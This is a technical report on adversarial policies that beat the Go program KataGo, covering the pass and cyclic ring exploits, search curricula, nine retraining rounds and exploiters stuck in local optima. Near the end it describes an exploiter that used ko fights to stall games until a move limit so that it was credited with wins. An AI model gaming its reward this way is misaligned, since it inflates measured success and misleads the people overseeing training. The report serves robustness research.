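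Wang and colleagues measured the effect of such wrong predictions on an exploiter that had trained only against KataGo without search. Against KataGo with eight visits, the exploiter won 15.3% of its games when it predicted replies from the network alone, and 87.8% when it ran KataGo's search for every predicted reply. FAR AI's *Adversarial policies in Go*, a collection of games from the same project, describes eight visits as about the most this exploit can beat.

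Turning down the search also keeps the victim's network the same throughout the curriculum, so a misjudgement in that network exists at every stage, although more search may hide it. A curriculum built from earlier saved versions of the victim uses a different network at each stage, and the weaknesses may differ too.

### When a win over the weak victim misleads

An exploit is useful to the next stage only if it still partly works there. Wang and colleagues' exploiter won all 160 of its test games against KataGo playing without search, by getting KataGo to end the game too early. When KataGo searched with 16 visits, the exploiter's win rate fell to 8%, even with accurate predictions of KataGo's replies, and from 32 visits it could not exploit KataGo. Looking at a few positions ahead is probably enough for KataGo's search to show that ending the game would lose it.

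More search can also defeat exploits that survive the early stages of a curriculum. FAR AI's *Iterated adversarial training* describes an attack on a KataGo agent that had trained against earlier exploiters. The attack won 81% of games when the victim used 512 visits and 4% when it used 4,096. A curriculum's final score is a lower bound on the full-strength victim's vulnerability only if the test games are played against that victim at full strength.

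The exploit can become less effective from one victim to the next because training continues at every stage. If the win rate drops from 90% to 15%, the exploiter still wins often enough to learn. A drop to zero can leave it with no wins to reinforce, as happened with the chess exploiter. Smaller steps between victims reduce that risk.

A less visible problem arises when an exploit still works as the victim's search increases, but a better one exists. Suppose one trick wins 95% of games against a victim without search and 65% at 800 visits, while another wins 20% without search and 85% at 800. The curriculum rewards the first trick from the beginning, and by the time the second would win more often, the exploiter may have stopped trying it. The measured 65% would then be a valid lower bound on the win rate an exploiter could achieve at 800 visits, but 20 points below the second trick's win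 rate.

Knowing how Timbers and colleagues' Go exploiter won would help show whether this happened, but their 2022 text doesn't describe its method. In the comments on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, one of the researchers behind the KataGo attacks judged that it used a different exploit from theirs, mainly because one example board in an earlier version of the Timbers paper looked different, which is thin evidence. If the judgement is right, the search curriculum led to at least one weakness that the KataGo attacks had not used, but this doesn't show whether it was the victim's worst.

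## The first attacks on KataGo, where an easy exploit hid a deeper one

In the attacks on KataGo, an easy exploit kept training from finding a better one. After Wang and colleagues patched KataGo against that first exploit, a second run of the attack found a far stronger one, which also works against the unpatched KataGo. Both exploiters had networks of the same size and the same legal moves, so the difference between them came from training.

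In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 lines by 19. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling the last empty point next to it. A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and the game ends when both pass in a row. Under the computer rules for these games, each player gets one point for each of their stones on the board and one for each empty point in a region that touches only their stones. An empty region that touches both colours counts for neither player.

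### Getting KataGo to pass too early

The first exploiter secured one corner and let KataGo spread over the rest of the board. It then placed a few stones inside KataGo's area and passed. KataGo could have captured those stones by playing on, but it passed too, which ended the game. Because the stones were still on the board, most of the empty space in KataGo's area touched both colours and scored nothing, so the exploiter's corner was enough to win.

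Wang and colleagues looked at 250 of these games, in which KataGo played without search. It passed and lost in 247 of them. After its last move, it always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%, and on average it predicted a win by about 135 points. It was actually one move away from losing by an average of 86 points. KataGo had probably almost never reached such positions when playing against itself.

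*Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* recounts that some Go players doubted this was a real exploit, because two humans would have agreed that the stray stones were dead and that KataGo had won. But Wang and colleagues had switched off KataGo's options for human-style play, and it lost under the rules it had trained on most often.

Finding the exploit took 20.4 GPU-days of training (a GPU-day is a day of computing on one Nvidia V100 chip), compared with at least 15,881 to train KataGo. The exploiter won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo without search, which plays at about the level of a top-100 European player.

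Wang and colleagues then changed KataGo's code so that it could pass only when every legal move was inside territory it could not lose. Without search, the patched version won 456 of 1,000 games against the unpatched one, so the change barely affected its normal play. The exploiter lost all 1,000 of its games against the patched version. Its earlier success had depended entirely on one mistake, so these losses didn't show whether KataGo might make others.

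### A ring of stones that KataGo misjudges

Repeating the attack on the patched KataGo produced the cyclic exploit. The exploiter builds a small group that looks dead, and KataGo surrounds it with stones that form a ring. The exploiter then slowly encloses the ring until it can fill the last empty points and capture the whole ring, which usually decides the game.

In one game that an expert on the team analysed, the exploiter began the encirclement at move 74, and KataGo could still have saved the ring until move 189. The necessary moves would have been obvious to any human of KataGo's usual strength. In such games, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

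David Wu, who created KataGo, suspects that its network estimates a group's safety by passing information along the connected stones. In a ring, the information would keep circulating, and the network would count the same empty points several times. Swapping the colour of a single stone can break the ring while barely changing the rest of the position, and many versions of KataGo then evaluate the board very differently, which fits this explanation.

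The cyclic exploiter took 2,223 GPU-days to train, about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. It beat the patched KataGo in 95.7% of games at 4,096 visits. It did slightly better against the unpatched version, which shows that the patch had not introduced the weakness.

| Exploiter | GPU-days | Patched KataGo, no search | Unpatched, no search | Unpatched, 4,096 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 20.4 | 0% | 99.9% | Exploit fails from 32 visits |
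| Cyclic | 2,223 | 100% | 100% | 97.3% |

At ten million visits per move, the unpatched KataGo still lost 72% of its 50 games against the cyclic exploiter. With so few games, that figure could be off by about 12 percentage points either way. KataGo also ran 1,024 search threads at once to finish the games in reasonable time, which tends to weaken play at a given number of visits. But more search is unlikely to solve the problem. Wang and colleagues took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits, each at its last chance to win, and KataGo chose a losing move in all five even with a billion visits.

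The last column of the table is an unusually clear measure of optimization shortfall. The pass exploiter's network could have represented the cyclic exploit, since a network of the same size later did, but it left almost all of the weakness unexploited against KataGo at 4,096 visits. The comparison is a little unfair because the pass exploiter had trained only against KataGo without search, but the training schedule helps determine which exploit a run finds.

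### Why winning stopped the exploiter from looking further

An exploiter that wins nearly every game has almost as little to learn from as one that loses nearly every game. If it wins 999 games out of 1,000 and the results count as 1 and −1, the average result is 0.998, so each win is only 0.002 better than average. Tree search has the same problem, because the network predicts a win after most moves and the search has little reason to prefer an unfamiliar plan. The pass exploiter's winning margin kept growing after its win rate had reached nearly 100%, so its network was still changing, but it was getting better at the same exploit.

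The pass exploit was also much easier to find by accident. A variant of the random program described earlier that played near the edge of the board won 45% of its games as white against the latest unpatched KataGo without search. Only one of Wang and colleagues' simple programs, which mirrored KataGo's moves, ever beat the patched version, and it did so only occasionally. An untrained exploiter facing the unpatched KataGo would therefore have got most of its early wins from premature passes, and training would have reinforced whatever led to them.

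The cyclic exploit takes a long sequence of moves to work. While KataGo was passing early, many games probably ended before the exploiter could have enclosed and captured a ring. Even if it had captured a few, the cyclic exploit could have raised the exploiter's win rate by at most a tenth of a percentage point.

Patching KataGo was probably not the only way to make the exploiter find another weakness. The pass exploit stops working once KataGo uses 32 visits, so raising the visits in steps might have had the same effect. This is untested, because Wang and colleagues never continued the pass exploiter's curriculum into search. The exploiter might also have begun to lose every game, as the exploiter in chess did. The patch removed the easy exploit, but the new exploiter could still start against early versions of KataGo, which were weak in other ways.

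### Random weights and 28 victims

Wang and colleagues started both exploiters from random weights, partly to encourage them to look for weaknesses. They also assumed an attacker who can run KataGo's network on any position but cannot read its weights, and so could not start from a copy of it.

An exploiter with a random start loses many games in a row at first, but the extra prediction tasks described earlier help it learn more from those losses. A lost game has only one final result, but on a full-size board it also shows who ended up owning each of 361 points. Predicting ownership uses most of the same network layers as choosing moves, so those layers can begin to recognize safe and unsafe groups before the exploiter wins a game. Wang and colleagues say this only partly solves the problem, so they added a curriculum.

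The pass exploiter's curriculum had six saved versions of KataGo, starting with number 127 of 505. For the patched victim, Wang and colleagues started much earlier, at version 39, which had received less than 0.4% of the latest version's training steps. The full curriculum had 28 stages:

- Stages 1 to 11 used eleven saved versions, all without search and ending with the latest.
- Stages 12 to 28 used the latest version with more and more search, from 2 visits up to 131,072, roughly doubling each time.

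The exploiter moved to the next stage once it won more than 50% of its games, or 75% from the 2-visit stage onwards. A low threshold in the early stages limits how much the exploiter specializes in mistakes that later versions of KataGo don't make. Once the network stays the same and only the search increases, staying longer is less risky, and a higher win rate leaves more room for the drop at the next stage.

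The exploiter tended to specialize in particular versions of KataGo. Near the start of training, it learned to beat version 39, but the attack did not transfer well to version 127 or the latest version. Later, the attack that beat the latest version also worked on version 127, but much less often on version 39. The expert who studied the games thinks version 39 made many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save the group. He doesn't think it was any better at recognizing the trap. The pass exploiter also became narrower as it trained, and its win rate against version 127 eventually fell to about 22%.

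The early stages may therefore have taught the exploiter more about general skills, such as capturing stones, than about a specific exploit. A run with the same budget but no early versions would show how much those versions contributed.

Search greatly increased the computation needed in the later stages. The cyclic exploiter needed about 11 times as many training games as the pass exploiter but 109 times as much computation, because each game takes more computation as the victim's visits increase.

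### A long wait for wins against search

For most of its training, the exploiter did poorly against KataGo at 4,096 visits. After about 200 million training steps, it was winning more than 95% of its games against the latest KataGo without search. According to *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, it needed another 300 million steps to reliably beat KataGo at 4,096 visits. It then mastered harder victims with little extra training. The curriculum had reached only victims with 256 visits by step 498 million, and it covered the remaining stages, up to 131,072 visits, in the last 47 million steps.

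The exploiter changed its approach several times during training. At around 220 million steps, it got KataGo to build a large group, usually not a ring, that was nearly out of empty points, and then captured it before KataGo reacted. This worked well against KataGo without search but almost never when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits. From about 270 million steps, the exploiter relied mainly on rings, but it still struggled against search for another 200 million steps.

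Wang and colleagues think the main obstacle was the short delay between KataGo's last chance to save the game and the capture of the group. When the delay was under three moves, KataGo at 4,096 visits usually detected the coming capture. Late in training, the exploiter began to set traps with longer delays. The delay averaged 6.4 moves in a sample of 25 wins by an earlier version of the exploiter against KataGo at 1,600 visits, and 8.4 moves in 25 wins by the final version against KataGo at ten million visits.

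This helps to explain why the improvement looked sudden. Lengthening a trap from one move to two wins no more games against a victim that looks three moves ahead, so the win rate at 4,096 visits stayed flat even as the exploiter got closer to winning. The low-visit stages of the curriculum could reward these smaller improvements. The score margin also showed progress well before the win rate rose. From about 250 million steps, the exploiter lost by gradually smaller margins at 4,096 visits.

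Adam Gleave, one of the lead researchers, recalled in 2023 that after the team patched the pass exploit, they began to doubt that their method could beat the stronger KataGo. They considered cancelling the run and let it continue only because they had idle GPUs. A few days later, the win rate jumped. He didn't say whether this was the first success against KataGo without search or the later one against KataGo with search. In either case, if they had cancelled, they would have had a low win rate against a victim that a longer run could beat almost every time.

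Moderately more compute than the pass exploiter used would not have revealed the deeper exploit. Ten times as much would have been 204 GPU-days, while the cyclic exploiter was winning 64.6% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits after 750 GPU-days and 94% after 1,206. The remaining thousand or so GPU-days raised its win rate by less than two points, although they also included training against much stronger search.

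### A small network that also used KataGo's

The exploiter's network needs about 0.7 billion arithmetic operations to evaluate a position, while the latest KataGo network needs 33.4 billion, nearly 48 times as many. The exploiter also searched less, using 600 visits per move even when KataGo used ten million. Giving the exploiter more than 600 visits did not help and may have lowered its win rate.

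A small network was enough because the exploiter only had to reach one type of position and evaluate it better than KataGo did. It played Go poorly in general, losing to amateurs and ranking at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level, on a public Go server. Within its narrow range, though, a small network can be very accurate. Near the end of its games, the pass exploiter predicted that it would win 98.6% of the time, and it won 98.8%.

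However, the exploiter's search used KataGo's own large network to predict replies, so part of the exploiter's ability came from KataGo. The exploit works without this help. A strong human player on the team learned it from the game records and won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on the same server. The exploiter also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero, another superhuman Go program, even though it was still predicting KataGo's replies rather than Leela Zero's.

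Network capacity may still matter. The expert examined ten of the cyclic exploiter's losses and found four in which it missed a chance to capture the ring immediately or within a move. Its generally weak play may have contributed, and a larger network might have made fewer such errors or reached the breakthrough sooner. But network size alone does not explain why an exploiter with a network of this size fails against a strong victim.

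### What wrong predictions of the victim cost

Wrong predictions of the victim's replies can also make a good exploit fail more often. As described earlier, the pass exploiter won 15% of its games against KataGo with eight visits in one test and 88% in another. Its weights were the same in both tests, so the wrong predictions account for the whole gap. Giving the exploiter more visits did not compensate for them, because its deeper search still relied on the wrong replies.

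Running the victim's full search for every reply is too expensive against a strong victim, but a rough version may be enough. Out of 50 games against KataGo with a million visits, the cyclic exploiter lost nine, and in five of those it had reached a winning position before making a mistake. Wang and colleagues returned to these five positions and let the exploiter predict KataGo's replies with different amounts of search:

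| Visits for each predicted reply | Positions where the exploiter chose a correct move |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 5 |
| 10 | 2 of 5 |
| 100 | 3 of 5 |
| 10,000 | 4 of 5 |
| 100,000 | 5 of 5 |

At 100 visits per reply, this adds about 60,000 visits per move, which is small compared with the million that KataGo was using. If the exploiter had won all three games that this corrected, its record would have been 44 wins out of 50 instead of 41. Its score at a million visits was therefore probably several percentage points too low for a reason that had little to do with its network.

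Training against victims that search can also reduce the problem. The final cyclic exploiter did well against KataGo at up to 128 visits with predictions that took little compute because they treated KataGo as if it did not search. Accurate predictions added nothing, because the exploiter had learned to set traps that still worked when KataGo searched.

### Starting from an early KataGo network

Wang and colleagues warm-started an exploiter against the patched KataGo, beginning from version 63, which had about 1.5% of the latest version's training steps. The exploiter learned to win consistently, but through a flaw the patch had created.

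The flaw involves a standoff called seki, in which two opposing groups share their last empty points and whoever plays there first loses stones. Both players should leave the area alone and pass if they have nothing else to do, but the patch forbids KataGo from passing in this situation. In one example, the unpatched KataGo passes and wins by 8.5 points, while the patched version has to play in the standoff, loses its stones and ends up 25.5 points behind.

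The warm-started exploiter lost to the unpatched KataGo, so its wins against the patched version showed that the patched program was exploitable but revealed nothing about KataGo's original weaknesses. The patched KataGo also had the cyclic weakness, but training gave the exploiter no incentive to find it once the standoffs worked, just as the pass exploiter had stopped at early passes.

Version 63 already played some Go, which may have made standoffs easier for it to find than for a network starting from random weights. But there was only one run of each kind, so the two could have found different exploits by chance. Several runs from each starting point would show whether starting from version 63 mattered. Either way, a patch that restricts the victim's moves can give the next exploiter an easy target. Testing the new exploiter on the unpatched victim, as Wang and colleagues did, shows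 whether this has happened.

### Retraining KataGo, then retraining the exploiter

KataGo's developers responded to the cyclic exploit by training KataGo against it instead of adding a fixed rule. From mid-December 2022, about 0.08% of its self-play games began from positions in which the exploit was already under way. Wu selected these positions by hand from the exploiter's games. All other self-play continued as before.

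The exploiter stayed fixed at first, and its win rate fell steadily over the next months. It had won all 50 test games against the last large network from before the change, which played with 200 visits. It won none of 50 against a network of the same design from May 2023, even though that network played with only 32 visits. Without search, the new network still lost 5.9% of its games.

These results show that KataGo had learned to handle this particular exploiter, but not whether a similar attack would still work. Wang and colleagues therefore resumed the exploiter's training. They first trained it against an intermediate version of the retrained KataGo, raising KataGo's search from 32 to 1,600 visits. They then switched to the May 2023 network, starting again at 32 visits. At nearly every stage, the exploiter had to win 75% of its games before moving on.

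After 1,155 more GPU-days of training, the adversary won 188 of 400 games (47%) against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits. At 100,000 visits, it won 7 of 40. It still captured rings, but in the game that Wang and colleagues show, the ring was now in the middle of one side instead of in a corner. FAR AI contrasts this with the pass exploit, which a simple rule stopped.

With an even split of colours, a 47% win rate gives a lower bound on exploitability of minus 3 percentage points, so the score alone does not prove that the retrained KataGo is exploitable. The games are better evidence, because the exploiter won by capturing large groups that KataGo could have saved, and the version it had started from played like a beginner in other respects. An opponent that could also play normal Go well when the ring attack failed would very likely win more than half its games.

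The retraining did make KataGo harder to exploit. The original attack had reached a 64.6% win rate at 4,096 visits after 750 GPU-days of training from random weights, while the new one reached 47% after 1,155 GPU-days from a trained exploiter. Two crashes wasted some of the new attack's training time. The exploiter's win rate against the original KataGo also dropped from 97.3% to 55.8%.

Wang and colleagues stopped training at a 47% win rate because of a conference deadline, while the rate was still rising. They roughly estimated from the curve that about 10,000 GPU-days might bring it above 90%. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, later trained exploiters that beat KataGo networks from December 2023 and May 2024, which had been trained on such positions for much longer.

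## Retrained KataGo agents and exploiters that got stuck

When an exploiter fails against a retrained victim, either the retraining worked or the exploiter's training was inadequate. Tseng and colleagues faced this ambiguity repeatedly as they alternately retrained KataGo and its exploiter for nine rounds. Several victims looked safe until a later exploiter beat them.

### Nine rounds of retraining

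Tseng and colleagues started with the 2022 KataGo network and the original cyclic exploiter, which had beaten it by capturing rings of stones. In each round, they first trained KataGo further. It played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest exploiter and the rest against itself, to preserve its ordinary playing strength. Once KataGo's win rate against the exploiter levelled off, they froze the new KataGo and trained the exploiter further against it. "Victim 5" and "exploiter 5" are the KataGo and exploiter networks from the fifth round.

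Using 256 visits, each victim soon won more than 95% of its games against the previous exploiter. Training the nine victims took 282 GPU-days, while training the nine exploiters took 5,114, about 18 times as much. The last column of the table gives the most visits each victim used during its exploiter's training.

| Round | Victim's training (GPU-days) | Exploiter's training (GPU-days) | Exploiter's steps (millions) | Victim's highest visits |
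|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 150 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 253 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 213 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 983 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 535 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 228 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 372 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 230 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 622 | 512 |

Exploiters 5, 6 and 8 did especially poorly against their own victims at 16 visits or more. If the experiment had ended after round 8, victim 8 would have looked like a success.

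Exploiter 9 then won 59% of its games against victim 9 at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536, although it had trained only against victims with up to 512 visits. It also beat every earlier victim at 4,096 visits, including victims 5, 6 and 8. All nine exploiters had networks of the same size and the same legal moves, so the networks of exploiters 5, 6 and 8 could have represented policies that did at least as well against those victims as exploiter 9 did. For whatever reason, training left these three exploiters far short of what their networks could have achieved.

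The 2022 KataGo network did better against victim 9 than exploiter 9 did. It won 66% of its games against victim 9 when both used 4,096 visits, because the retraining had slightly weakened KataGo's ordinary play. With an even split of colours, that means victim 9's exploitability is at least 16 percentage points, compared with the lower bound of 9 from exploiter 9. The 2022 network is much larger than the exploiter's, so the seven-point difference could be a representation gap. But playing an existing strong program against the victim takes almost no compute compared with training an exploiter, and in this case it gave the better bound.

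### Stuck, stopped early or facing harder victims

Tseng and colleagues suspect that exploiters 5, 6 and 8 got stuck in local optima, each refining the first attack that had some success. They acknowledge that these exploiters may instead have needed longer to learn to beat their victims. The exploiters may also have stopped training too soon.

Early stopping plausibly explains why exploiters 6 and 8 got stuck. They trained for about 230 million steps, less than a third as many as exploiter 9. Exploiter 7 was due to stop at 200 million steps, but its win rate began to rise noticeably faster at 190 million, so the team let it continue to 372 million. Exploiters 6 and 8 could have been close to a similar improvement when they stopped. Exploiter 5 fits this explanation less well, because it trained for 535 million steps without getting past a victim with 32 visits.

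There is also some evidence that later victims were harder to learn to beat. Exploiter 3 needed 273 GPU-days to reach a victim with 256 visits, while exploiter 8 trained for 308 GPU-days and reached only 16 visits. By then KataGo had trained against eight exploiters instead of three, and its training data still included games from all of them. Yet victim 9 had trained against nine exploiters, and exploiter 9's win rate rose faster than those of exploiters 5, 6 and 8.

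That comparison is not entirely fair, because exploiter 9 had other advantages. It started from exploiter 8's network, so it kept whatever the earlier runs had learned. After 82 GPU-days, the team also changed the victim's training settings to match those used in the tests. Exploiters 5 to 8 had only one of those changes, so some of exploiter 9's progress may have come from training under conditions closer to the tests.

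The attacks give some support to the idea of local optima. All nine exploiters captured rings, but they built different groups inside them. Exploiters 7 and 8 relied on ko, a position where the players could recapture a single stone forever if the rules allowed it. Exploiter 9 first settled on a very consistent inside shape with two kos, then abandoned it for a small diamond of stones. An exploiter leaving a local optimum would probably change its play in this way. Comparing its win rate just before and after the change would show whether the diamond made it successful.

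Training exploiters 5, 6 and 8 for several hundred more GPU-days would help to distinguish between the explanations, especially if new exploiters were also trained against the same victims from other starting networks. If the old exploiters improved steadily, their training had stopped too early. If they did not improve while the new ones succeeded, they were probably in local optima. Slow progress in every run would suggest that the victims were harder to exploit. On the existing evidence, exploiter 5 is the most likely to have been in a local optimum, and exploiters 6 and 8 may only have needed more training.

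A failed exploiter also affects the next round, because the next victim trains against it. Tseng and colleagues doubted whether KataGo learned anything useful from training against such weak exploiters.

### Three exploiters against the same victim

Exploiter 9 had trained for a long time against victims 1 to 8. To see whether victim 9 could withstand an attacker without that history, Tseng and colleagues trained two more exploiters against it. One started from a copy of the original cyclic exploiter saved after 227 million steps, when it could beat KataGo playing without search but did not yet rely on rings. The other started from the finished cyclic exploiter. Both trained against victim 9 as it used more and more search, up to 512 visits.

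| Starting network | Training against victim 9 (GPU-days) | Total, including the starting network | Win rate at 4,096 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiter 8 | 1,005 | 7,337 | 59% |
| Early copy of the cyclic exploiter | 1,237 | 1,401 | 4% |
| Finished cyclic exploiter | 211 | 2,434 | 5% |

At 512 visits, the two new exploiters won 81% and 91% of their games. The one with the early start was winning over 60% at 256 visits after about 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original exploiter had learned to beat the 2022 KataGo. From tests at 256 and 512 visits alone, a researcher might have concluded that nine rounds of retraining had achieved nothing, and from tests at 4,096 visits alone, without exploiter 9, that they had nearly solved the problem.

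The early-start exploiter's attack probably fails against more search because the capture comes so soon after KataGo's mistake. The exploiter gets KataGo to build a ring held together by bamboo joints. A bamboo joint is two pairs of stones with two empty points between them, and if the opponent plays on one point, the player connects on the other. The exploiter then threatens to split a joint, and KataGo connects it. The connecting stone fills the ring's last empty point, so the exploiter captures the whole ring on the next move. KataGo could have saved the ring by capturing one of the many loose stones the exploiter had left around it. The original exploiter succeeded against deep search only after it had learned to set traps with longer delays, and the early-start exploiter began from a copy made before then.

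The exploiter with the later start begins its games by passing several times. When it passes as Black, KataGo could win immediately by passing too, because White receives extra points for moving second. A KataGo setting prevents that pass, and with the setting off, the attack no longer works when the exploiter plays Black. Tseng and colleagues had expected the later start to produce the stronger attack, because the finished cyclic exploiter already beat a strong KataGo at high visits. They were surprised that the later start did no better than the early one at 4,096 visits.

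Computing power alone cannot easily explain these results. The early-start exploiter trained against victim 9 for longer than exploiter 9 did, although exploiter 9 had far more total training. The later-start exploiter trained against victim 9 for only 211 GPU-days, but its progress had levelled off by then.

Tseng and colleagues suggest that training depends heavily on its path, and that the starting network, the curriculum or chance can determine which attack an exploiter learns. Starting from an exploiter that already beats a strong victim at high visits might steer training away from attacks that work only at low visits. However, they note that two exploiters started from finished ring attacks and faced similarly simple curricula, yet only one did well at high visits. The two exploiters had different victims, which could also explain the difference.

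With only one run from each starting network, nobody can tell how much of the difference came from the start rather than chance. The learning curves don't help much either, because the early-start exploiter improved fairly steadily before levelling off, and it might have stayed there or suddenly improved as the original exploiter once did. Tseng and colleagues could not predict how much more training it would need to win even 10% of its games at 65,536 visits.

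### Starting from the victim's own network

Tseng and colleagues trained an exploiter against the original 2022 KataGo, starting from a copy of the victim's network. The exploiter's win rate stayed flat for 50 million training steps, by which point their other exploiters had shown clear progress. This happened even though a copy would seem to be an ideal start, since one that searches as much as the victim should win about half its games.

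The copy probably got stuck because it already played strong ordinary Go, not because it lacked wins. A badly built ring trap loses games that ordinary play might win, so training would discourage the first attempts, making ordinary play a local optimum. The original exploiter started from random weights, so it had no good style of play to give up.

This was a short run, though. The original cyclic exploiter needed about 200 million steps to beat the 2022 network reliably, even when that network played without search. Tseng and colleagues acknowledge that the copied network might eventually have improved. Starting some of its training games with a ring already in place would show whether it could learn the attack but was failing to discover it.

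### An early start that led to a new exploit

KataGo's developers began retraining it against ring positions in late 2022, so its December 2023 network had received about a year of this training. Tseng and colleagues trained two exploiters against that network. One started from the 2023 exploiter that Wang and colleagues had continued training against an earlier retrained KataGo, and it found another ring attack. The other started from the early copy of the cyclic exploiter and found an unrelated trick.

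In this "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly lets the exploiter capture two stones, as if it could then capture one back. The rules forbid this recapture because it would repeat an earlier board position. One of the exploiter's apparently dead groups then survives, and KataGo loses a large area. The exploiter won 91% of its games this way at 512 visits, but its win rate fell sharply above 1,024 visits.

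KataGo's developer explained the weakness in the comments on *Beyond the Board*, the research team's summary of the work. Similar shapes appear fairly often in normal games, where giving up the two stones is usually harmless because the rule against repetition doesn't apply. The network's predictions in the gift positions did not change when he switched between versions of the rule. The mistake becomes clear within two or three moves, so search corrects it more easily than a ring trap.

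Older KataGo networks probably also had the weakness that the gift exploiter attacks. After Tseng and colleagues disclosed the attack, KataGo's developer found that these networks misjudge the same positions. The gift exploiter won no games against the 2022 KataGo even at four visits, probably because it had learned to set up such positions against only one network. The original exploiters never used the weakness, although they could have done so against the older networks.

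The developer also argued in the comments on *Beyond the Board* that which ring attack an exploiter finds is fairly arbitrary. Rings can be large or small, solid or loosely connected, with a living or dead group inside, and each combination can pose a different problem for KataGo. Self-play rarely produces rings, so KataGo can be weak against many of these combinations at once. Once an exploiter finds one that works, training does little to push it toward others.

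The two main ring exploiters that Tseng and colleagues trained against the official KataGo networks support his view. The first trained for 1,098 GPU-days against a series of networks leading up to December 2023. It won 65% of its games against the December network at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. The second trained for 293 GPU-days against the May 2024 network. It never played the December network in training, yet beat it in 35% of games at 65,536 visits. The first exploiter had almost four times the training and more relevant opponents, but its win rate at 65,536 visits was still at least eight percentage points below what a network of its size could achieve.

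Tseng and colleagues think the first exploiter had found a narrow form of the attack that small changes could not easily improve. That exploiter almost always built the same shape inside the ring, while the second used a larger, oblong ring. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, tried to copy both attacks by hand against the December network. The first took him more than 20 attempts at 512 visits, but he succeeded with the second on his third attempt at 4,096 visits.

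### Curriculum steps that were too large

The fourth round of retraining shows how a badly chosen easier victim can waste an exploiter's time. Exploiter 4 first trained against a copy of its victim that was saved five million steps into the victim's training and used 128 visits. It then moved to the finished victim, which used 64 visits, but won only 3% of its games and showed no sign of improving.

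Tseng and colleagues trained the exploiter further against the intermediate copy of the victim, but it then won only 5% of games against the finished victim at 64 visits. They next lowered the finished victim to four visits and raised the search from there, which worked. They think they could have started at four visits and saved 420 GPU-days, about a third of the round's exploiter training.

Training against the intermediate copy was probably poor preparation for the finished victim. KataGo had learned to defend against the previous exploiter after that copy was made, so the new exploiter could keep beating the copy with moves that no longer worked against the finished victim. In later rounds, the team dropped intermediate copies and began with the finished victim using very few search visits.

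Earlier versions of the victim can still help an exploiter that starts from random weights, as the original cyclic exploiter did. But exploiter 4 could already capture rings, and the finished victims in these experiments were always vulnerable at one visit.

At a 3% win rate, exploiter 4 would have won about 30 of every thousand games, so it had something to learn from. But those wins may have had too little in common, or depended on mistakes that the victim seldom repeated. The number of wins alone therefore doesn't show whether a curriculum step is small enough.

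Even steps between low visit counts can be too large. The gift exploiter began training against a victim with four visits. When the victim went directly to eight, the exploiter's win rate dropped sharply and it made almost no further progress. Tseng and colleagues added stages at five, six and seven visits, after which the exploiter could progress again. From eight visits onwards, they doubled the number of visits at each stage.

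Later in the same run, after about 700 GPU-days, the curriculum moved from 128 to 256 visits too soon. The exploiter did poorly at 256 and was not learning well, so the team returned it to 128. To their surprise, its win rate recovered, and the early move seemed to cause no lasting harm. In this case, poor progress at the harder stage was a reason to return to the easier one instead of ending the run.

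An exploiter can advance to stronger victims too early because its win rate is measured poorly or because the threshold is too low. The first ring exploiter against the December 2023 network reached victims with 1,024 visits because unrepresentative samples of games had made its win rate look too high, and the team moved it back to 256. Samples can be skewed this way if, for example, the exploiter's wins finish sooner than its losses and the program checks only the first games to end.

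Tseng and colleagues usually moved an exploiter to the next stage after it won 75% of its games, but they raised the threshold to 90% for victims with many visits, typically 512 or more. An exploiter that stays longer at the earlier stage learns less per game, but it can play many more games with the same compute.

### Games that the exploiter refused to finish

The gift exploiter also found a way to collect reward without beating KataGo in the normal sense. The team used a patch against early passing when training against victims with few visits. The patch made games longer, and some reached KataGo's limit of 1,600 moves, so the team cut the limit to 900 on a full-size board to save computing time.

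After 475 GPU-days, the researchers noticed that the exploiter was using ko fights to prolong many games until the games reached the new limit on length. The training program then scored the board as it stood, so the exploiter could be credited with a win in a position it would lose if both sides played on. These games were also slow, so the exploiter got less practice in the same computing time.

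Tseng and colleagues raised the penalty twice:

| GPU-days into training | Reward for reaching the move limit | Share of games reaching it |
|---|---|---|
| Before 632 | Result on the board | 59% just before the change |
| From 632 | −1, a loss | Fell to 22% |
| From 836 | −1.6 | Fell to 0% |

Counting these games as ordinary losses wasn't enough, because a heavy loss cost more. KataGo's reward also depends on the final score, so an exploiter that lost the whole board could receive −1.35. Stalling for −1 was better than that. If a win is worth 1 and every loss is heavy, playing on is better than stalling only if the chance of winning, p, satisfies

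p − 1.35(1 − p) > −1

This requires p to be above about 15%. A struggling exploiter would often be below that level, so it would do best to stall in the games where it needed to learn how to win. A reward of −1.6 removes this reason for stalling because it is worse than any normal loss.

Stalling disappeared only about halfway through the run, but the exploiter still went on to find a strong attack at 512 visits. Before the first penalty, its measured win rate may have included games it would have lost if they had continued, and this could have moved the curriculum forward too soon. Tracking how games end as well as who wins would reveal this kind of problem earlier.

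### When the victim plays better in tests than in training

Some exploiters won much more often in training than in evaluation because KataGo used different settings in the two. KataGo's usual training settings make it vary its moves and explore unfamiliar positions, which helps it learn through self-play, while its match settings make it aim for the strongest move. An exploiter that trains against KataGo on its training settings therefore practises on a weaker opponent than it faces in evaluation.

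After its search in tests, KataGo subtracts a margin for uncertainty from each move's estimated value and chooses the move with the highest result, called the lower confidence bound. Suppose one move has an estimate of 0.60 but a margin of 0.15 because it has few visits, while another has an estimate of 0.57 and a margin of 0.02. The bounds are 0.45 and 0.55, so KataGo chooses the second move. KataGo's creator left this setting off in self-play because it slowed learning, although it makes KataGo stronger in matches.

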